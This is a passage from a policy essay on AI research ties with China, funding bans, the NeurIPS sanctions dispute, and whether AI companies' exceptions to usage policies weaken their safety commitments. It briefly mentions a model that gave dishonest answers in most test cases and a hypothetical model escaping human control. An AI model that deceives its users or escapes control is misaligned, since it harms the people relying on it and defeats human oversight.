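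British and American public money funded some of this research. The University of Bath listed Zhejiang Lab as a partner in a $13 million British-funded programme that worked on gait recognition. The Shanghai institute's papers acknowledged American public funding at least 17 times, 13 of them from the National Science Foundation. Chinese laboratories rarely appear as recipients of these grants, so checks on recipients miss them.

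All four studies come from interested parties. The Human Rights Foundation campaigns against authoritarian governments, and Strategy Risks sells advice on the risks of doing business with China. When the defence report was released, the Select Committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, introduced a bill to restrict such research. Germany's foreign ministry paid for the MERICS study, which is the oldest of the four and the most favourable to continued cooperation.

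The share of defence-linked partners depends heavily on how "defence-linked" is defined. The Select Committee counts the Seven Sons, every university that China's defence science agency helps to run, state arms companies and the police. A cancer study by one of these universities therefore counts the same as a paper on missile guidance. MERICS found many medical and environmental papers of this kind. MERICS also left out Tsinghua, which does important military AI research, so such a count can be too low as well as too high.

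Another weakness of the energy funding figure is that authors often cite the contract that pays for an entire national laboratory, including its buildings and equipment. The committee complained that this hides how much support a project received. A paper can also be counted this way when the department contributed very little to it.

A joint paper shows that two people worked together, but not what either of them learned. The studies use published methods as a sign of what is learned through other routes, although published methods are the route to which a partnership adds least. That measure can understate or overstate learning, because a student can learn a great deal without publishing anything, and two professors can share a byline after exchanging a few emails.

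In one case, the Select Committee did more than count papers. It obtained documents, apparently from the Chinese Academy of Engineering, about a 12-year partnership between an American materials scientist and a Chinese institution. According to the documents, the partnership helped China develop materials for "cutting-edge defense weapons and equipment". If the documents are genuine, they are much better evidence of transfer than any number of papers. They may still overstate the partnership's contribution, since scientists everywhere exaggerate the importance of their work to the officials who fund it. No comparable document about AI has come to light.

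### From a joint paper to a targeting system

MERICS singles out a 2022 paper that is about as close to military use as open research gets. One author worked at the Bundeswehr University Munich, which the German armed forces run. The others worked at the PLA Information Engineering University, which was then under the branch responsible for cyber, electronic and psychological warfare. Together they used machine learning to extract information from satellite or aerial images.

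Identifying which pixels in a satellite photograph form a road, a building or a vehicle is one of the first steps in automated targeting. Later steps would be to distinguish a tank from a lorry, fix the vehicle's exact position, track it, establish whose it is and pass the result to someone who can order a strike. Each of these needs other software, and most need data that universities do not have.

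PLA staff helped write the paper, so the method did reach the PLA. The public evidence does not show that any unit adopted the method, that it works on military satellite images, or that it was better than what the PLA already had. It also does not show what the German partner contributed, which could have been the central idea or some help with the English. MERICS suspects that many authors with European addresses are Chinese nationals studying or working in Europe temporarily, in which case some "European" contributions come from people trained in China. The method could also map flood damage or failing crops.

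The partnership is still hard to defend. The German army's university was helping, at least a little, an institution that exists to make a potential adversary's forces more effective, and it could have studied floods with a civilian partner. A German official could refuse permission without proof of a working weapon. The paper is much weaker evidence that European research has already improved Chinese targeting.

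### Bans by list

American funders have recently stopped weighing such cases one by one. On 8 July 2026 the NSF announced that leading researchers on its grants may not use its money to work with any organisation on certain government lists (12 lists, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*). They also may not hold a post at a listed organisation or take its money while the grant lasts. AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026) reports that the NSF called its existing precautions "not sufficient" and plans to apply the ban in the 2027 fiscal year.

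A new NSF policy would ban most collaborations with Chinese scientists, according to Mervis (2026). Two years earlier, the NSF's head of research security had introduced a system for assessing each proposal and warned against being "fixated on achieving zero risk". The Union of Concerned Scientists objects in *Research at Risk* that the lists replace carefully constructed procedures for judging individual collaborations.

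The Pentagon has also added some of China's best-known universities to its own list, which the state newspaper China Daily criticised as harmful to American science (*Pentagon list threatens US science edge*, 2026). It also told 30 American universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding (Peck, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*, 2026). On 19 October, the Pentagon announced that these reviews had ended more than 80 collaborations with Chinese organisations. The same day, the Select Committee on the CCP noted that Moolenaar wants Congress to pass a similar ban for all federal research money.

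A list is simple to apply and treats all American scientists alike, but it restricts work based only on the partner. MERICS recommended considering the topic as well, which would stop the satellite paper but allow a cancer study with the same university. A list also misses risky work at unlisted universities, such as the swarm hardware that Beijing University of Technology sold to the PLA.

These conditions apply to government-funded research. A professor with an NSF grant will soon be unable to use it for a paper with a listed university, while a company that funds its own research can write one as long as it respects export controls. If the danger lies in what the Chinese partner learns, it doesn't matter who paid for the research. Companies arguably have more valuable knowledge to share, since they build the most capable models.

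### The case for working together

Responding to the 2019 criticism of Microsoft, Ding argued that American security benefits from laboratories like the one in Beijing, and that "some degree of leakage is the tradeoff". Microsoft Research Asia has produced important advances in AI, and Microsoft owns the results. MERICS likewise found that knowledge increasingly flows both ways, particularly in computer vision, where China leads. By 2021 more than a fifth of Britain's AI papers had a Chinese co-author. Four in five of the European–Chinese papers that named a funder had Chinese money, so China was often paying for work that Europeans shared.

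People also move in both directions, and the United States has gained a great deal from this. MERICS credits researchers born in China with a crucial role in American AI. Joint projects often introduce students to future employers abroad. If those students cannot come to the United States, the PLA may benefit instead. In the discussion of Microsoft's internship rule that Ding translated, a student at a listed university wrote that American firms had stopped hiring there and that graduates mostly joined Huawei, followed by military units and state-owned companies. This is one anonymous comment, but the incentive it describes is plausible.

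The Select Committee replies that the exchange is unequal. China restricts foreigners' access to its main academic database, and official programmes encourage Chinese scientists abroad to "serve the motherland" through part-time posts and joint research. Nearly 2,000 Chinese nationals work in the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the committee regards their presence as a standing channel for transferring knowledge. Department officials told the committee that they wanted these visitors to see how advanced American laboratories were and go home discouraged. The committee called this "stunningly naïve", and the criticism has some merit. But its summary gives the number of visitors without identifying what knowledge they took home or estimating what American science would lose without them.

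Suspicion also harms scientists who have done nothing wrong. Reuters reports that Washington has investigated a growing number of Chinese scientists at American universities over alleged ties to China. A rule based on institutions is fairer than one based on nationality, but it will affect scientists born in China most, because they are the most likely to have a former supervisor or classmate at a listed university. Governments can also draw up lists carelessly. When the US government briefly restricted Tongji University in Shanghai, Ding compared this to treating every student at Caltech or Johns Hopkins as part of a military programme.

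Research on AI safety has the best claim to an exemption. If a Chinese developer's model escaped human control, people elsewhere would suffer too, so American laboratories have reason to want Chinese laboratories to know how to prevent this. MERICS reports that many experts consider such cooperation necessary, and that Siemens studies safe and ethical AI with partners in China. Some safety methods would also help an army, because commanders want systems that reliably follow orders. A funder could take this into account by judging the research topic, which a ban based only on lists does not allow.

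### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026 the restrictions reached NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Its new handbook for authors linked to a US government sanctions tool and in effect barred papers from companies such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. The California-based foundation that runs the conference said it had to comply with American law.

Within days, senior Chinese researchers resigned from their roles at the conference, and the China Computer Federation urged its members to withdraw unless the rule changed (Caixin Global, *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants*, 2026). On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest body for scientists, accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony" into academic life (Tang, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, 2026). The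 association stopped paying for members to attend and no longer counts NeurIPS papers as results in its funding programmes (Reuters, in The Standard, *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*).

The organisers then backed down. NeurIPS (2026) explained that the tool covered "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than the conference had to follow, blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers, and apologised. The corrected link leads to a Treasury page on sanctioned people and companies, according to The Transmitter. Caixin Global described the original ban as applying to the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, but NeurIPS's account implies that the ban was broader. The conference still excludes anyone the law requires it to, and says its policy now matches those of other international conferences.

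Concern about leakage to the PLA would have been a poor reason for the ban. A paper that Huawei submits to NeurIPS makes knowledge from China available to Americans. Huawei gets reviewers' comments, contacts and prestige in return, but excluding it would have hurt readers outside China more than the PLA. NeurIPS justified the ban only by its legal obligations, and when these turned out to be narrower than its rule, it had no other reason to keep the restrictions that the law didn't require.

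The conference opens in Sydney on 6 December. Its organising committee includes staff from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Peking University. One of the people in charge of papers on evaluations and datasets works for Ant Group, which Anthropic does not accept as a customer.

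## Whether uneven rules weaken safety commitments

Companies that relax their usage policies for some customers also ask the public to trust them with more dangerous decisions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published a safety framework, a plan for testing new models for dangerous abilities and deciding what protections they need. Outsiders can check little of this work, so they mostly have to rely on what the companies tell them. Critics argue that a company that bends its written rules for an important customer has shown that its promises are unreliable. That argument holds only if the way a company treats customers is a good guide to how it keeps its other promises.

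### What makes a promise credible

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people believe a promise when they can see that breaking it would hurt whoever made it. The political scientist James Fearon later distinguished two ways a government can convince others that it is serious. It can sink costs, for example by paying for a military build-up that an uncommitted government would not bother with, or tie its hands, for example by making a public threat that voters will punish it for abandoning. An AI company sinks costs when it turns down a large contract, and ties its hands when it publishes a rule that its staff and customers can hold it to.

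A promise constrains a company only if someone would notice a breach. When a company promises not to serve a certain country, anyone there can test the promise by trying to open an account. But hardly anyone outside an army's classified network can check a company's promise that the army will not use its model for mass surveillance.

A credible rule also has to hold for a company's most important customers. Schelling observed that someone negotiating the same point with many parties can refuse more convincingly, because everyone understands that a concession to one will have to go to the rest. A developer with one public rule for all armies could tell the Pentagon that every other defence ministry the developer supplies would soon get the same exception. The developer loses this advantage if it makes exceptions in secret, because the other ministries don't know to ask for them.

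Voluntary codes often carry no penalty for breaking them. The American chemical industry adopted one, called Responsible Care, in the late 1980s. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that Responsible Care members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical firms. A company can join such a code to help its reputation and change very little.

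### How exceptions could damage trust

Secret exceptions make it almost impossible to establish that a company has broken its rules. Suppose a journalist discovers that a European air force is using Claude to design bombs. Anthropic's usage policy bans weapons design, so the air force may be in breach, but Anthropic may also have secretly permitted the work under its government clause. Neither the journalist nor another air force that Anthropic has turned down can tell which is true.

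The strongest buyers are often armies and intelligence agencies, which can do more harm with a model than almost any private customer. If a company makes concessions to them, other customers may conclude that its rules are negotiable for anyone important enough. They might also wonder whether it would shorten a safety test for a buyer in a hurry. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, drew a similar inference about business conduct in general. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from what their companies did, and called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

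The effect on foreign governments could be the most serious, because some safety measures need their agreement. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development, but only if developers in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify. China's government would have to believe that such a pause was about safety. It has some reason to doubt this, since Anthropic justifies its ban on Chinese-owned customers partly by American strategic interests, and the US government used export controls in June to block foreigners' access to two models. A Chinese official might conclude that Americans talk about safety when they want to stay ahead, and refuse a joint limit.

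### Arms exports and other defences

Companies can reply that unequal treatment is normal when the product is dangerous. Governments sell weapons to some countries and refuse others, and few people think this proves they lack principles. EU member states assess arms exports against eight published criteria, including respect for human rights in the buyer's country and the risk that the weapons will end up elsewhere. They also notify one another when they refuse a licence.

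The comparison supports different rules for different customers, but not secrecy about the reasons. Critics can accuse a European government of a double standard by pointing to the criterion it ignored. AI companies have published few criteria that critics could use in the same way to challenge their exceptions for governments.

Another defence is that Anthropic sank a large cost, in Fearon's terms, by keeping two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude. But this is mainly evidence of its commitment to those two limits, since the company had offered to drop most of its other restrictions on the military.

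The best argument that uneven rules don't weaken safety commitments is that usage policies and safety frameworks contain different kinds of promise. A usage policy mostly restricts what customers do, while a safety framework restricts what the developer does with its own models. A company might sincerely believe both that democratic armies should have wide freedom to use AI and that nobody should release a model that helps terrorists make a virus. Critics can answer that the same executives decide both matters under the same commercial pressure, so their conduct in one area is at least some evidence of how they will act in the other.

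### Anthropic's two decisions in February 2026

Anthropic tested this last argument by accident. On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave the company his ultimatum, it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it had introduced in 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the new version dropped the earlier commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put the required protections in place before its models became more dangerous. It also turned some of Anthropic's future obligations, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry.

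Anthropic kept its existing protections and added new forms of disclosure. It now publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report that also covers some models it uses only internally. The old commitment was also weaker than many people thought, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

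Anthropic argued that a pause would achieve little if less careful developers carried on. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason for the change. He said the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, since finding them could force a very expensive delay. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes this account and adds that Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under that pressure.

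Two days after dropping the pause commitment, Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms. Its argument about competitors would have supported accepting them too, since xAI already had. Anthropic could answer that it lost one customer and some related business by refusing the Pentagon, while it might lose its place among the leading developers during a long pause. That difference is real, but it implies that the company keeps its commitments only when the expected loss is below some limit.

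Dropping the pause commitment suggested that the company gives way under pressure, but two days later it refused a customer. This is only one company in one week, but it is good evidence that firmness with a customer and firmness about safety do not always go together.

The pause decision, unlike the military exceptions, clearly reduced trust in Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises people relied on, making later coordination with other laboratories and governments harder. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". Williams and Freund also report a loss of trust, but they think being honest about constraints is better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow. Mowshowitz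 agrees that Anthropic was right to admit the change, and he credits it for standing up to the Pentagon. He has more hope in companies taking a stand now than in promises to take one later.

Anthropic has since slowed down voluntarily. On 30 November it announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The delay is evidence against the prediction that Anthropic would never hold back. It is weaker evidence that the company will keep a costly promise, because Anthropic chose when to pause and for how long, and its shares rose by about 7 per cent on the news.

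### The wider record on voluntary commitments

The most systematic study of such promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They divided eight of AI companies' commitments to the Biden administration into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

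A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. The study therefore measures what companies disclose better than what they do. The study still matters for credibility, because outsiders can only judge the evidence they have.

Gallagher describes cases where companies did publish enough for outsiders to challenge them. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model whose answers were dishonest more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model whose answers had been dishonest in 71.9 per cent of cases, and said the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework appeared to require. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were meant only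 for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.

xAI and OpenAI each made an exception to a safety rule, much as other companies make exceptions to usage policies, but neither seems to have done so for a powerful customer. Both had products to release, and each decided whether the rule it had written applied.

The Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. The same four companies also reversed bans on military work between 2024 and 2026. This pattern is more suggestive and supports the critics, because the same companies retreated from both kinds of promise in roughly the same years, but it does not show that one retreat caused the other. The reviewers blamed competition for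 much of the retreat on safety, and competition for defence contracts could also explain the retreat on military use.

The institute's grades, however, do not support the idea that a company with more exceptions in its usage policy will be worse at safety. Anthropic, which openly makes government exceptions, came first of nine companies with a C+, while xAI, which had few rules to make exceptions to, failed. This is a rough comparison, partly because the grades take military work into account. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns.

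### Public opinion and foreign governments

Americans seem to like companies that set limits. On 25 February, the pollster Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 67 per cent thought technology companies had a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government disagreed. In the same survey, 47 per cent regarded penalising Anthropic as government overreach, while 29 per cent considered it necessary for national security. After the refusal, Claude overtook ChatGPT in phone app downloads for the first time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026).

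The same refusal destroyed the Pentagon's trust in Anthropic, so a company cannot always gain credibility with everyone. Anthropic's increased credibility with the public also did not reflect confidence in the industry. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026), nearly three in four Americans thought technology companies were doing too little to prevent harm.

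Public distrust of AI is hard to attribute to uneven rules. The Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* cites a 2025 poll, taken before most of the disputes over military contracts, in which 60 per cent of Americans distrusted AI somewhat or fully. People also have other reasons for distrust, such as lawsuits over chatbots and suicide.

None of these polls or scorecards directly measures the effect of uneven rules. Researchers could measure it by showing some people only a company's usage policy and others both the policy and its government exceptions, then asking both groups how much they trust the company to test its models. A similar experiment with officials would be more useful but harder to arrange.

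Foreign governments have so far complained mainly about access. British, European and Emirati reactions to the restrictions on Claude models showed some resentment of American control, but in each case the government wanted to be more involved in the system.

China is a harder test because its companies face the strictest customer restrictions, but some cooperation has continued. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is a much smaller commitment for China than a limit on its own developers would be, but these steps suggest that uneven rules have not made every kind of agreement impossible.

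### Publishing exceptions

A company could publish each government exception it makes, stating which prohibition it relaxed, for what type of customer, why, and what limits remain. Anthropic did much of this for foreign intelligence analysis in 2024, and OpenAI published excerpts from its Pentagon contract, which let critics press for a better surveillance clause. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend that companies report after six months what they have done to fulfil each of their voluntary commitments.

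Governments may object that an enemy could exploit a list of things an army's AI will not do. That risk is a good reason to keep operations and technical details secret, but stating that an air force may use a model for weapons design reveals little an enemy would not already assume. Selective publication is a greater problem, because a company can release its most reassuring clauses and withhold others that undo them. A legislative committee that read the whole contract in confidence could at least check whether the published parts were misleading.

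A company that publishes its terms also exposes itself to criticism that more secretive competitors avoid. As long as publication is voluntary, the companies with the most embarrassing terms have the most reason not to publish them.

### A standard government addendum

A developer could offer every government the same additional terms. This would strengthen its bargaining position in the way Schelling described, because it could not make a concession to the United States without also making it to France and Saudi Arabia. Outsiders would have one set of terms to study, and a government that wanted something different would have to ask openly.

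The same terms would have different effects in different countries, however. A clause that permits lawful surveillance under judicial oversight protects people only where judges are independent. A developer could set a few fixed prohibitions for every government and make other permissions depend on published conditions, such as independent courts. It would also have to be prepared to lose its largest customer over one word in its terms. Developers could reduce this risk by agreeing on common terms, but they might then be accused of colluding against a buyer.

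A government can also write the standard terms itself. The "any lawful use" language that Hegseth ordered for every Pentagon AI contract is uniform, but it gives suppliers almost no say. A common standard is therefore an improvement only if someone other than the strongest buyer helps write it.

### Auditing classified use

Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude. The Future of Life Institute reports that journalists asked Amodei about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but maintained that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. An auditor with a security clearance could check the records to establish whether that was true.

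The auditor might be an inspector general within the government or an outside body that both sides accept. Anthropic has begun to admit embedded evaluators, who are independent experts with access similar to an employee's. They can examine the company's own work, but the company cannot show them a customer's classified network if the company itself has no access to it.

An auditor would also need a clear rule to check. In Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University points out that "whole armies of lawyers" argue over what counts as illegal surveillance of Americans. Peter Asaro, who campaigns for limits on military robots, raises a similar problem with weapons. A system can produce a long list of targets for an officer to approve, so a human technically decides but the software does most of the choosing. The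 auditor would have to judge how carefully the officer had reviewed the list.

Gallagher objects more generally that audits achieve little when the standard itself requires little. Under a contract that permits any lawful use, an auditor could confirm only that the Pentagon had obeyed the law as the Pentagon interprets it. The government could also withdraw an inconvenient auditor's clearance, and the findings would probably stay secret. A short annual public statement on whether the auditor had found a breach would still be an improvement, because today even the developer may not know whether one has occurred.

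### Legislation instead of company discretion

A law could settle some of these questions for every supplier at once. EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) welcomes Anthropic's victory in court but argues that people's privacy should not depend on closed negotiations between the military and an AI company. EFF wants Congress to write privacy protections into law. Tillipman calls the current system "regulation by contract" and objects that contracts bind only those who sign them.

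Legislators might also weaken the existing limits. According to Gallagher, the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, but proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent verification. Congress could also bar suppliers from restricting lawful government use. Anthropic could not be sure of defeating such a law in court because, as EFF notes, Judge Lin left open whether a company's choices about the use of its technology are protected speech.

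California's SB 53 shows how companies may respond to a weak law. It requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework that Gallagher describes as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's legally binding commitments were therefore vague, and its more detailed ones remained voluntary.

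Stricter legislation could become outdated quickly, because legislators understand the technology less well than developers do. Gallagher suggests borrowing from accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. Such a board could update technical rules without leaving companies to write their own. The idea would probably be popular, since 86 per cent of Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A technical board is better suited to safety testing than to military use, where the main disagreements are about what a state should be allowed to do. Elected legislators have a better claim to decide that.

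Current proposals do not always cover both safety promises and use restrictions. Amodei wants federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and slower frontier development. A law confined to these would make safety promises much easier to enforce, but the rules on what the Pentagon may do with Claude would still depend on a contract.
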